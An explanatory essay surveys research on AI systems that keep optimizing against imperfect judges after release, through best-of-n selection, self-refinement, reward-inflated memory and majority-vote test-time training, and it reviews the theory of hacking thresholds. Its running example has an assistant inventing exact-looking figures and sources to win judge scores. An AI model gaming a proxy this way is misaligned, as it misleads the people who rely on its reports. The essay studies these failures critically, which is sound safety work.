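# Risks of AI agents that keep optimizing against a judge after deployment

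## How a deployed system can keep optimizing against a judge

A large language model produces text by assigning probabilities to what could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets during training and normally doesn't change afterward, so everyone who uses a given release uses the same model.

Some systems built on language models keep changing after release. The system attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the score alters what the system does next. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) calls this kind of updating on experience from deployment "test-time self-evolution".

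"Judge" here means whatever does the scoring. It may be a second language model, a small model that predicts human ratings, a vote among the system's own answers, or a count of how often users accept a suggestion. Each only approximates what people want, and live work usually has no answer key to show where the approximation fails.

### One turn of the loop

An agent is a language model that can act as well as write, for instance by searching the web or running code. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides one cycle of a self-changing agent into steps. The agent works on a task and gets feedback. The system then uses the record of the attempt to draft candidate changes to itself. It chooses one change or none, partly based on a score that stands in for usefulness. If it chooses one, it commits the change, and a slightly different agent takes on the next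 task. Chen and colleagues put a separate authorization check before the commit. Success on one task is some evidence that a change is useful, but not that it is safe to reuse everywhere.

Suppose a town council asks an AI assistant for a two-page report on how much water the town's pipes lose. A language-model judge grades each draft from 1 to 10 for accuracy, clarity and completeness. The judge sees only the draft and the grading instructions, and it can't open the database that holds the meter readings. Its grade is the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is whether the council comes away with a correct picture of the pipes, which the loop never observes. Suppose also that the judge gives higher grades to drafts full of exact-looking figures, whether or not the figures are right.

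### What the score can change

The simplest loop changes only which draft the assistant sends. In *best-of-n*, the assistant writes n drafts and sends the one the judge grades highest. Search extends this to unfinished drafts by having the judge score several openings and the assistant continue the best of them. The model's weights don't change, but the council receives a different mix of reports than it would if the assistant wrote only one draft of each. Researchers measure that shift with the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sources of text assign the same probability to every output and grows as one favours outputs the other would rarely produce.

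Suppose one draft in fifty contains an invented figure that the judge rewards heavily. The chance of getting at least one such draft is about 8% with four drafts and about 87% with a hundred, and when one appears, the system picks it because it scores highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in experiments. As the number of drafts, n, grows, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises until a turning point, called the *hacking threshold*, and then collapses.

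*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) limits self-evolution to changes that persist and alter later behaviour. Best-of-n does not meet this definition, because the next request starts from the same model, but it still puts optimization pressure on the judge.

A second kind of loop changes the text that the model reads. In *self-refinement*, the judge returns comments along with its grade, and the assistant repeatedly rewrites the report in response. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested such a loop on college application essays. One copy of a model graded an essay for grammar, depth, detail and style and wrote suggestions, and a second copy revised the essay, over five rounds. The model's weights did not change, but each revision still aimed at a better grade from an imperfect judge. In the council's case, the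 judge's comments call for more specifics, the assistant adds them, and by the fifth round some of them have no source.

An agent can also reuse the text in later tasks. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, describe agents that store the request, response and score from each finished task. When a similar request arrives, the agent retrieves this record and uses it as a precedent. In the water report example, the assistant stores the report with its score of 9 out of 10, and when the next town asks about its pipes, it copies the features that earned the 9. According to *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), most memory methods take their scores from tests, benchmark labels or success in the environment. ReasoningBank, a system that distils strategies from past attempts, relies on a language-model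 judge instead.

The third kind changes the model's weights. It is called *test-time reinforcement learning* when it happens on the unlabelled inputs that the model is supposed to handle. The model makes several *rollouts*, or complete attempts at the task, and the judge scores them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common recipe for comparing the rollouts on one request, which subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four drafts of the water report score 6, 6, 7 and 9, the last one gets about +1.6 and the first two get about −0.8 each. The update then makes the last draft more likely and the first two less likely. A penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model limits how far the updates move the model.

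*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this without a separate judge. The model answers each question 64 times, and the loop treats the most frequent answer, called the *pseudo-label*, as correct. Rollouts that match it earn 1 and the rest earn 0. Voting needs short answers that a program can extract and compare (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*). The council's assistant would therefore have to train on the judge's grade.

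A weight update can change how the assistant responds to any request, not just the one that prompted it. After enough updates, the assistant writes figure-heavy reports for every user, including on subjects the judge never graded. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports a similar effect in ordinary training. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the model trained with it refused to answer 98% of new questions of that type.

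### Kinds of judge and what they work from

| Judge | What it works from | What anchors the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | The request and the finished output | Human ratings or comparisons in its training data |
| Process reward model | A solution so far, step by step | Step labels, from people or from an automatic estimate |
| Language-model judge | The output plus any rubric or reference answer in its prompt | The written criteria and the judge's own training |
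| Agentic judge | The same, plus what it finds by opening files, searching or running code | Partly, those findings |
| The model's own confidence | The probabilities it assigned to its output | Nothing outside the model |
| Vote | The final answers of many rollouts | Nothing outside the model |
| User behaviour | Clicks, edits, acceptances | What users do, which may differ from what serves them |

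The entries differ most in how much outside evidence informs the score. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that language-model judges spread because human ratings are slow and costly and raters disagree, while a model can grade any number of outputs and comes close to human judgement on many open-ended tasks. But an ordinary language-model judge sees only the text it is given. If a coding agent writes that it fixed a bug, the judge can assess how convincing the account is but can't check whether the program now runs. An agentic judge could run the program. In the council's case, it could open the meter database and catch the invented figures. However, the survey compared several agentic judges on benchmarks of human preference and found uneven gains.

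Process reward models score each step of a solution because a single score at the end doesn't show where the reasoning failed. Labels for the steps are hard to obtain. Yang and colleagues describe one workaround, Math-Shepherd, which has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and scores the step by the fraction of attempts that reach the known answer. However, *VeriGate* (2026) notes that process reward models are learned models and can be biased or exploited in ways that a trustworthy check of the final answer cannot.

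Confidence and voting take little compute and need no second model. They are also the most circular signals, since a model can assign high probability to a wrong answer and can give the same wrong answer most of the time. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified two-answer case that more rollouts make the vote more stable but cannot correct a majority that is wrong to begin with. Signals from users bring in outside evidence, and some companies train on them live, as Cursor does for its coding models.

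*Ground truth* is a check on correctness that depends on neither the system nor its judge, such as running a program against tests or measuring an outcome. Such checks work because verifying an answer is often far easier than finding it. In an example from He and colleagues, finding an antiderivative may be hard, but checking a proposed one takes arithmetic at a few sample points. A compiler also checks a strong model's code as reliably as a weak model's.

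Even these checks have limits, as Yang and colleagues explain. People write the tests, and a program can pass an incomplete set while doing something nobody wanted. Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, can confirm that the proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the mathematician had in mind. Using tools does not by itself supply ground truth either. Some systems run code while they reason, but their reward still comes from comparing the final answer with a stored one. Much everyday work allows only partial checks. A program could verify that the columns in the water report add up and that its cited documents exist, but whether the report focuses on the right pipes is a matter of judgement.

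### Names for what goes wrong

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls, whether or not the system intends to cheat. Pan and colleagues define it as a divergence between the judge's scores and those of human graders using the same rubric. The council's assistant would meet that definition by taking the judge's comments at face value.

*Drift* is the gradual movement of a system's behaviour away from what its developer tested before release. It can happen without any single step looking wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that one way drift could arise is if the loop keeps changes that worked locally while its selection rule leaves out constraints that matter elsewhere. Drift can also occur without a judge. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) updated agents' weights during a task by training them to predict text from the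 task, including their own recent output. When an agent got stuck, it trained on its own repeated failures, which risked entrenching them. The updates are stored in a small add-on to the weights that resets after each task, so any drift ends there, but many memory systems have no such reset.

*Collapse* is a loss of variety or accuracy as the loop settles on a few outputs, right or wrong. Its form depends on the reward. When He and colleagues rewarded a model for the total probability of its answer, the answers became very short, because every extra word lowers that probability. When they rewarded low average uncertainty per word, the model padded its answers with repetition. Both stem from *sharpening*, the concentration of probability on answers the model already preferred, which helps when those answers are mostly right.

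### Why anyone runs such loops

These methods often work. Zuo and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, from 12.9% to 40.2% without using labels. The same model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Memory can also help, even when the agent grades its own work. On BIRD, a benchmark that asks for database queries, Asadolahi and colleagues found that an agent scored 52.4% without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory, and 56.9% when they corrected its inflated grades.

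Another reason to use a judge after deployment is that expert labels are expensive. Wang and colleagues, in their work on majority votes, observe that new or specialized domains may have neither labels nor a reliable checker. A model with fixed weights can adapt to such a domain only through what it reads. Memory allows some adaptation without retraining, including to one user's preferences. These are good reasons to use such loops, and a developer who refuses all of them gives up these benefits.

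### What changes after release

Before release, a developer can choose the test questions, have the answers ready and repeat the test. After release, the requests are new and may come from fields the judge handles badly. Evidence of whether an output was good arrives late or never. For example, a council that asked the assistant for a report may learn that the figures were wrong only two years later, when it digs up the wrong street. By then the assistant has stored the report, reused it and perhaps trained on it.

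The system being tested also changes. A safety evaluation describes the system as it was when tested, and the system is no longer quite the same once it has rewritten its memory or weights. Chen and colleagues therefore argue for evaluating systems over a sequence of updates. They want checks both when the system commits a change and when it later reuses that change, since a record that was harmless in the setting where it was created can do damage in another.

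Very few studies observe this directly. Most imitate deployment by running the loop on benchmark questions with the answers hidden, then using the answers to measure the results. Zuo and colleagues trained a model on each benchmark's questions and then scored it on the same questions. Asadolahi and colleagues kept true correctness out of the memory loop and used it only for measurement.

This makes the gap between proxy and true reward visible, which live systems rarely allow, but it also simplifies the problem. Benchmark questions mostly have one correct answer, and no users change their behaviour in response to the system. The set of questions is also fixed, so the loop can train on it repeatedly (80 episodes for the small AIME set), whereas a live request may come only once. Zuo and colleagues list learning from continuously arriving data as future work.

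The researchers also have the answers, so they can see when the true reward peaks. An operator cannot find that point from the judge's scores alone. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes a method for stopping at the hacking threshold, but the method needs a one-time calibration on samples of the true reward, which the paper lists as a main limitation.

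## What theory says about selecting outputs by an imperfect score

Best-of-n is the easiest loop to analyse mathematically because the model and the judge stay fixed and the operator changes only the number of drafts. Most of the results below concern a single request and assume that the drafts are independent.

### Best-of-n and soft best-of-n

Best-of-n always sends the draft with the highest score. *Soft best-of-n* instead picks one of the n drafts at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score). The constant λ sets how much the score counts. At λ = 0 every draft has the same chance, and as λ grows the procedure approaches ordinary best-of-n. For the four drafts of the water report, which scored 6, 6, 7 and 9, the soft version sends the highest-scoring draft 81% of the time with λ = 1 and 55% with λ = 0.5.

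Ordinary best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so theorists usually replace each score with its percentile among the outputs the model could have written for that request. A draft at 0.9 outscores 90% of them. A single random draft is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, while the percentile u of the highest-scoring of n drafts has probability density n × u^(n−1), which concentrates near 1 as n grows. With 64 drafts, the winner comes from the judge's top 1% almost half the time. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that the usual tests of judges average over the whole range of scores, most of which selection rarely picks from. A flaw in the judge's scoring of the top 1% barely changes that average but can affect which output users receive.

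### How far selection moves the outputs

Many papers give the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original model as log n − (n−1)/n, using natural logarithms, which is about 0.64 for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.9 for n = 1,024. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model that gives two answers equally often. Selection can at most return the preferred answer every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For long texts, where any exact wording is very unlikely, the formula is close to the true divergence as long as n is not too large.

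Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n outscores a fresh draft from the original model at most n/(n+1) of the time, which is 80% for n = 4, 98.5% for n = 64 and 99.9% for n = 1,024. Going from 64 drafts to 1,024 therefore adds little even by the judge's scores, while the bound on the KL divergence nearly doubles.

### The winner's curse

Best-of-n often selects a draft that the judge has overrated, just as the highest bidder in an auction for something of uncertain value has often overestimated it. The more drafts there are, the more likely it is that the winner won by luck. Suppose that all the drafts are equally good and that the judge's scores contain random, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of one point. The top score is then about 1 point too high on average among 4 drafts, and about 2.5 points too high among 100.

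Selection can still improve the draft the system sends, even when it inflates the score. Suppose now that the drafts do differ, that their true quality varies as much as the judge's errors, and that the two are independent and bell-shaped. On average, half of the winner's lead in score comes from better quality and half from the judge's error. The judge overrates the best of 100 drafts by more than the best of 4, but the best of 100 is still better on average. True quality can fall as n grows only if, somewhere along the scale, outputs with higher scores tend to be worse.

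### A worked example

Suppose the score is the percentile, and true quality equals the score up to 0.95 and is zero above that. In the council's case, the drafts scoring above 0.95 could be those with invented figures that look exact. Averaging true quality over the probability density of the highest of n scores gives an expected quality of n/(n+1) × 0.95^(n+1).

| Drafts (n) | Average score of the winner | Chance that the winner is above 0.95 | Expected true quality |
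|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 96% | 0.04 |

The factor n/(n+1) is the benefit of choosing among more drafts, which soon levels off. The factor 0.95^(n+1) reflects the shrinking chance that every draft misses the flawed band. The hacking threshold is n = 4. With 64 drafts, the system almost always sends a worthless one, even though the judge is exactly right about 95% of outputs.

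A rarer flaw takes more drafts to show. If the flaw affected only the top 0.1% of outputs, expected quality would peak at 0.94 with 31 drafts but still fall to 0.37 with 1,000.

### How many times the curve can turn

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* studies the general pattern behind such examples. Its main theorem covers methods with a single setting, such as n in best-of-n, that controls how hard they select. The theorem assumes that true quality is bounded, as on a rating scale, and that increasing the setting always raises the odds of sending a higher-scoring output rather than a lower-scoring one. Best-of-n satisfies the second assumption. Under these assumptions, as the setting increases, expected true quality either moves in one direction or reverses direction exactly once, which leaves four possible cases.

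| Case | Expected true quality as n grows | A judge that could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | Rises throughout | Higher scores always go to better outputs |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | Scores track quality except near the top |
| "Reward grokking" | Falls, then rises | Scores mislead for ordinary outputs but pick out the best |
| Immediate decline | Falls from the second draft on | Higher scores go to worse outputs |

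The paper calls this result the "inevitability of reward hacking", which overstates it. Steady gain is one of the four cases, so the theorem does not show that every judge will be hacked. It proves that there is at most one turning point.

Even that needs a condition which the theorem leaves out. Suppose true quality is 1 for percentiles from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.9 to 0.999, and 0 everywhere else. This measure is bounded, as the theorem requires. Expected quality then falls from about 0.40 with one draft to 0.28 with two, rises to 0.95 with 50, and falls again to 0.37 with 1,000.

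Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-n curve never has more turning points than the curve of true quality plotted against the score. This guarantees at most one turning point only if quality turns at most once as the score rises. An extra draft changes the result only when it scores higher than the current best, and its effect is the difference in quality between the two. With n drafts already drawn, this comparison depends mostly on score percentiles around n/(n+1). Raising n in effect moves a smoothing window up the quality curve, which can remove turning points but not add them.

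The missing condition affects when an operator can safely stop adding drafts. If quality rises to a single peak as the score increases and then falls, the operator can stop at the first n where another draft fails to help. In the example with two good bands, the same rule would stop at one draft and miss the 0.95.

### What decides whether quality falls

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies tasks where each answer is either right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Sampling two answers instead of one helps exactly when a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. Benchmarks that ask a judge to pick the better of two answers roughly measure how often this happens. With many samples, success depends on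 whether right or wrong answers produce the more extreme scores.

Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers both follow bell curves, and right answers average one point more. If the wrong answers' scores are more spread out, the highest wrong score eventually overtakes the highest right score as the number of drafts, n, grows. Yano and colleagues estimate that this crossover happens at n = exp(d²/2s²), where d is the difference between the averages and s the difference between the standard deviations. If the standard deviation for right answers is 1, the crossover comes at about 7 drafts when the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, and at about 3,000 when it is 1.25. The formula is an approximation, and the crossover is not exactly the best n. Still, the formula suggests that the threshold would be hard to guess, since changing the wrong answers' standard deviation by a quarter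 of a point moves it more than 400-fold.

Picking the highest-scoring of n drafts is safe at large n if the judge's scores are more spread out for right answers than for wrong ones, but it is still less reliable than using a perfect checker. If the scores follow bell curves, the chance of failure shrinks only roughly as a power of n, rather than exponentially as it does with a perfect checker.

Gui and colleagues consider scores that equal true quality plus an error unrelated to quality. An extremely high score can then come from an excellent output or a very large error, and the shape of the error distribution determines which is more likely.

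- With bell-shaped errors that have a standard deviation of one point, the odds that a draft scoring 4 is right are about 33 to 1. They keep improving at higher scores, so more drafts always help, though more and more slowly.
- With errors whose probability falls off exponentially (a Laplace distribution with a scale of one point), the odds stop improving at about 2.7 to 1. However many drafts the system draws, about 73% of the winners are right.
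- With *heavy-tailed* errors, where huge mistakes are rare but far more common than under a bell curve, the odds get worse again. For one standard example, Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, they are 2.5 to 1 at a score of 4, 1.2 to 1 at 20 and 1.04 to 1 at 100. The best n is 11, and beyond it results drift back toward those of a random draft.

In practice, the judge's errors probably do depend on output quality, which can make selection less reliable. If the judge's scores vary most for bad outputs, best-of-n can do worse than random selection even when the errors are bell-shaped. Scores for reports with invented figures could plausibly vary this much, being very high when the judge accepts the figures and very low when it doesn't.

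### When a KL penalty does not help

The KL penalty in weight updates depends on the judge being reliable for outputs close to those of the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed. A model can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence from the original model close to zero and no gain in true quality.

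Suppose a flaw makes the judge give a score of a million to one output in a trillion. A model that learns to write this output once in 100,000 attempts gains 10 points of average score. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.00015, because it behaves as before in nearly every attempt. No plausible penalty on KL divergence would prevent this. If the chance of a score above t fell off as e^(−t) instead, the same gain would involve a KL divergence of about 10.

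When errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty raises true quality, without limit if quality has no ceiling. Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. They checked two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests but does not prove that the errors are too. Their theorem about heavy-tailed errors shows only that bad solutions exist, and whether training finds one depends on how training proceeds.

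Bounding the score removes this failure, because a judge that grades from 1 to 10 cannot give a score of a million. But bounding doesn't protect best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores and not their size. The worked example illustrates this, since none of its scores exceeds 1.

### Coverage and pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, make no assumption about how the judge's errors are distributed. They describe each request with two numbers. The first, ε, is the judge's typical error, calculated as the square root of its average squared error on the original model's outputs. The second, C, measures *coverage*, which is how readily the original model produces the outputs that an ideal system would send. C is the average, over the ideal system's outputs, of how many times more likely the ideal system is to produce each output than the original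 model is, so a smaller C means better coverage. For example, if one in 50 of the original model's reports is good, and the ideal system sends only those good reports with the same relative frequencies, C is 50.

If quality is measured from 0 to 1, best-of-n falls short of the ideal system by at most about C/n + ε√n, ignoring constants and logarithms. The C/n term shrinks with more drafts because they are more likely to include a good one. The ε√n term grows because a judge with a small average error can still make rare, large errors. For example, a judge with ε = 0.05 might be exactly right about 99 outputs in 100 and wrong by 0.5 about the other one. With 100 drafts, there is a 63% chance that at least one is badly misjudged, and it may well be selected if the judge overrates it. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss grows as √n even though coverage is good.

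They also prove that no selection method can guarantee a loss much below ε√C. Best-of-n comes close to this limit if n is well chosen and coverage meets a stricter condition, that no output is more than a moderate number of times likelier under the ideal system than under the original model. The council example meets this condition because every good report is 50 times likelier under the ideal system. If only average coverage is good, best-of-n's worst-case loss scales with ε^(2/3) at best. Halving the judge's error then cuts that loss by only about 37%, while the best possible method would halve it.

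Raising n, the number of drafts, finds better outputs but also relies more on the judge's extreme scores. Huang and colleagues separate these two effects with a method based on *pessimism*, which means discounting high estimates that have little evidence behind them. The system scores a batch of drafts and uses the scores to set a cutoff. It then draws new drafts and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. A separate setting, β, controls how cautious the method is by limiting how many times likelier any output can become, however many drafts the system draws.

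In the worked example, β = 0.125 puts the cutoff at the median score and makes no output more than four times as likely as before. Expected quality is about 0.65 however large n becomes, whereas best-of-n peaks at 0.62 and falls to 0.04 by 64 drafts. A less cautious β of 0.02 gives about 0.51, so the method still needs tuning, but the quality from a poorly chosen β doesn't fall further as the computing budget grows.

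With the right β, the method's guaranteed loss matches the theoretical limit up to a constant. But the right β depends on ε and C, which an operator normally doesn't know. Caution about unfamiliar outputs can also mean passing over an unusually good one. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call the method overly conservative in practice and instead lower each output's score according to how unfamiliar it looks. They prove that this beats best-of-n in a simplified linear model, under assumptions they call somewhat strong.

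### Where the threshold lies

An operator cannot find the hacking threshold for a particular judge from these results alone, because the equations that define it contain the true reward. For soft best-of-n, for example, the best λ is the point at which higher scores, among the outputs the system sends, are no longer associated with higher true quality. The stopping method in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* therefore needs its calibration. The threshold can also differ between requests, and Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know in practice, especially for each request separately.

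Yano and colleagues estimate the crossover without labels. They fit two bell curves to the judge's scores and assume the group with the higher average is the right answers. This assumption fails when the judge scores wrong answers higher on average. Gui and colleagues show that the same overall pattern of scores can occur with either right or wrong answers at the top, so we can't determine which from scores alone. They also tried to use the spread of the top scores to predict which judges needed a limit on n, but their predictions were no better than chance.

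True scores help only up to the largest number of drafts the operator has tested. Gui and colleagues prove that measuring quality up to some number of drafts cannot rule out a fall in quality at larger numbers, because the judge's flaw may affect only outputs too rare to have appeared. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, a flaw confined to the 0.01% of outputs the judge scores highest can change expected quality by at most 0.006 with 64 drafts, but by as much as 0.63 with 10,000.

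## What theory says about models trained on their own agreement

Test-time reinforcement learning changes the model, whereas best-of-n does not. When the judge is a vote among the model's own rollouts, training also changes the judge. He et al. worked out what happens when a model trains this way repeatedly on the same question. Here the "majority" answer means the most frequent one, even if most rollouts give other answers.

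### One round of training

Training with a KL penalty maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the reference. In the exact solution, the probability of each output is its probability under the reference model times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

With majority voting, only outputs that end in the majority answer earn the reward of 1. If that answer had total probability p before the round, the exact solution gives it

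p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

afterward. In other words, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). With β = 1, that factor is about 2.7, and an answer that starts at 0.40 goes to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93.

He et al. treat these figures as upper bounds because real training takes one gradient step per round, which covers only part of the distance to the exact solution. This assumes modest steps, because the exact solution balances the reward against the penalty and a large enough step could overshoot it.

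He and colleagues use the model from the start of each round as the reference model, so the penalty limits how far the model moves in each round but not in total. If the reference were always the original model, the exact solution would stay at 0.64 as long as the majority answer stayed the same. Their default training settings leave out the penalty.

### Where repeated rounds lead

He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if that answer stays the same from round to round and each update raises its probability. The remaining gap eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round.

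The proof relies on a stronger version of the second assumption, in which each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the exact solution. Otherwise the probability could keep rising but level off, for example going from 0.40 to 0.55 to 0.625 and on toward 0.70. The theorem's stated rate, a factor of e^(−1/β) per round, also holds only if every update reaches the exact solution. With β = 1, such updates would shrink the gap by 63% per round near the end, while updates that covered a tenth of the distance would shrink it by about 6%.

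He and colleagues checked the assumptions on four mathematics problems, with 1,024 rollouts per round. The answer that led at the start of each problem had 7% to 15% of the rollouts, kept its lead throughout, and had at least 98.5% after 50 rounds. But their usual training runs draw only eight rollouts per question, which makes it much less certain that the same answer will stay in the lead. An answer with a probability of 7% is missing from 56% of samples that small.

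In the limit, the model produces only outputs that end in the first majority answer, in the same relative proportions as before training. This is an extreme case of sharpening. A single attempt by the trained model gives the same answer as a vote among the original model's rollouts. Accuracy on that question therefore goes to 100% if the first majority was right and to 0% if it was wrong.

The same mechanism can raise or lower average accuracy over a set of questions. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on questions where its majority answer is right, and 30% of the time on questions where its majority answer is wrong. If the majority is right on 70 of 100 questions, training raises average accuracy from 51% to 70%. If the majority is right on only 30, training lowers it from 39% to 30%. Agreement among the rollouts, which is the proxy reward, reaches 100% in both cases.

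*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines sharpening more broadly, as any process that makes a model more likely to produce outputs it scores more highly by its own measure. It cites the success of earlier self-training methods as strong evidence that a model's highest-confidence outputs are often its best.

Neither voting nor the convergence theorem applies to a whole report on water losses. He et al. only sketch a proof that extends the argument to several rewards based on the model's confidence, and the sketch leaves out self-certainty, which rewards next-word probabilities that are far from uniform. Their claim that all such methods converge toward sharpening therefore goes further than their proof.

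### Wrong majorities and unlucky samples

In their paper on majority votes, Wang and colleagues distinguish two reasons a vote can be wrong. The model's *population majority*, the answer it would give most often over unlimited rollouts, may be wrong. Or the population majority may be right, but sampling noise leads the rollouts in one sample to favour another answer.

Suppose the council asks its assistant how many cubic metres of water the pipes lost in March, and the paperwork doesn't say which units one meter uses. In 60% of rollouts the assistant assumes litres and answers 1,200. In the other 40% it assumes gallons and answers 1,900, which is correct. The majority vote can then be right only if correct answers are overrepresented in the sample. Wang and colleagues show that, with m votes, the chance of this is at most e^(−2m × gap²), where the gap is the difference between 40% and 50%,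 or 0.1.

If a single rollout is wrong 60% of the time, the chance that the vote is right is at most about 0.27 with 65 votes and less than 0.0001 with 501, so adding votes makes the error more certain. The actual chance with 65 votes is only about 5%, which means the vote is wrong about 95% of the time. Training then reinforces the error: with β = 1, the exact solution raises the probability of the wrong answer from 60% to 80%, 92% and 97% over three rounds.

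If 60% of the rollouts were right instead, the same bound would apply to the chance of a wrong vote, and more votes would help. Over many questions, the vote's error rate approaches the proportion of questions on which the population majority is wrong, and adding more questions of the same kind does not reduce that proportion. The analysis assumes two possible answers and a model that stays fixed while it votes. With more than two answers, a right answer with 40% of the rollouts could still win.

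### Why a wrong majority is hard to recognise

Suppose a second town sends the assistant identical paperwork, but its meter does record litres. The assistant's rollouts, stated reasons and confidence have the same distribution for both towns. A rule that uses only these must treat the two towns alike, so it cannot reliably identify the right answer for both, and someone has to check the meter.

In mathematics, by contrast, the question itself determines the answer. But a rule that uses only vote counts has the same difficulty, because it cannot distinguish a 90% majority for a wrong answer from a 90% majority for a right one. Wang and colleagues call a wrong population majority "generally unidentifiable" without external supervision, and their training method tries to reduce only the harm from sampling noise. A developer could use labelled questions to learn how often 90% majorities are right,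 but those labels are a form of external supervision.

Some methods use more than the number of rollouts that agree. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) connects rollouts that share an answer, use similar reasoning or have high confidence, then finds the most cohesive group. It derives a threshold at which this recovers a correct minority from a larger wrong group. The method therefore depends on correct rollouts being more cohesive than wrong ones, which can't be confirmed from the rollouts alone. In the council's case, the wrong rollouts all make the same assumption about the meter and could easily form the more cohesive group.

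### When two answers start close together

*Co-RL* (2026) analyses the two-answer case without assuming a stable majority. It proves that the average update favours whichever answer is more probable, right or wrong. An even split is an unstable equilibrium, so a small lean towards either answer grows on average.

Real training also has sampling noise, which can push the model toward either of the two leading answers. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often the answer that starts second wins. In their simplest model, each answer has its own adjustable score, and the runner-up's chance depends on the initial gap between the top two scores divided by the square root of the step size. In one simulated example with eight rollouts per round, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. By their formula, cutting the step size to a quarter would lower that to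 about 15%.

In a neural network, the answers share weights, so making an unpopular answer less likely can also lower the probability of whichever leading answer is more closely linked to it. This effect doesn't fade as the training steps get smaller, so taking small steps doesn't guarantee that the initial leader wins. Hwang and colleagues measured these links before training, using ten-option multiple-choice questions and three models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. Simulations based on the measurements were better at predicting whether the initial leader would win than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes.

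For one of the models, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of 500 questions, so noise can lead the model to the right answer as well as away from it. A correction has to happen early, since no other answer ever overtook the leader on the 1,792 questions that the researchers kept training on after one answer had reached 95%. The convergence theorem is therefore better at predicting that one answer will dominate than at predicting which one. These tests used single-letter answers, and Hwang and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to long reasoning and free-form answers.

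### Questions that share weights

In practice, one update combines the changes from a whole batch of questions, whereas the argument so far has mostly treated each question separately. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, estimate that with 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the rest comes from the other questions.

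Wrong pseudo-labels can do surprisingly little harm if their errors push the weights in unrelated directions, because the errors then partly cancel. Quadrupling the batch quadruples the useful signal that the questions share but only doubles the combined error. If the errors share a direction, they grow as fast as the signal, and a larger batch doesn't help.

Wilson and colleagues compared updates by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In all five models, the expected update from majority votes had the same direction as the one from true answers, to within measurement error. In one model, randomly reversing about 20% of the true rewards left the direction unchanged, but reversing the same share according to response length cut the similarity to 0.29. A learned reward model scored 0.98, slightly but measurably short of 1, because its preferences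 apply to every question.

They also trained a model on majority votes for 20 steps and tested it on hard problems it had not trained on. The trained model's majority answer was right on 13 of the 66 problems where the original model's was wrong, about three times as many as fresh samples alone would produce. He and colleagues similarly saw two unseen problems go from wrong to right while a model trained on other problems whose pseudo-labels were mostly wrong. An account that treats each question separately cannot explain these improvements.

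Training on true answers still worked better than training on votes. On the full set of 500 test problems, majority accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with true answers, but only to 77.2% with votes. The training runs were short and used one model, and errors from successive updates were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

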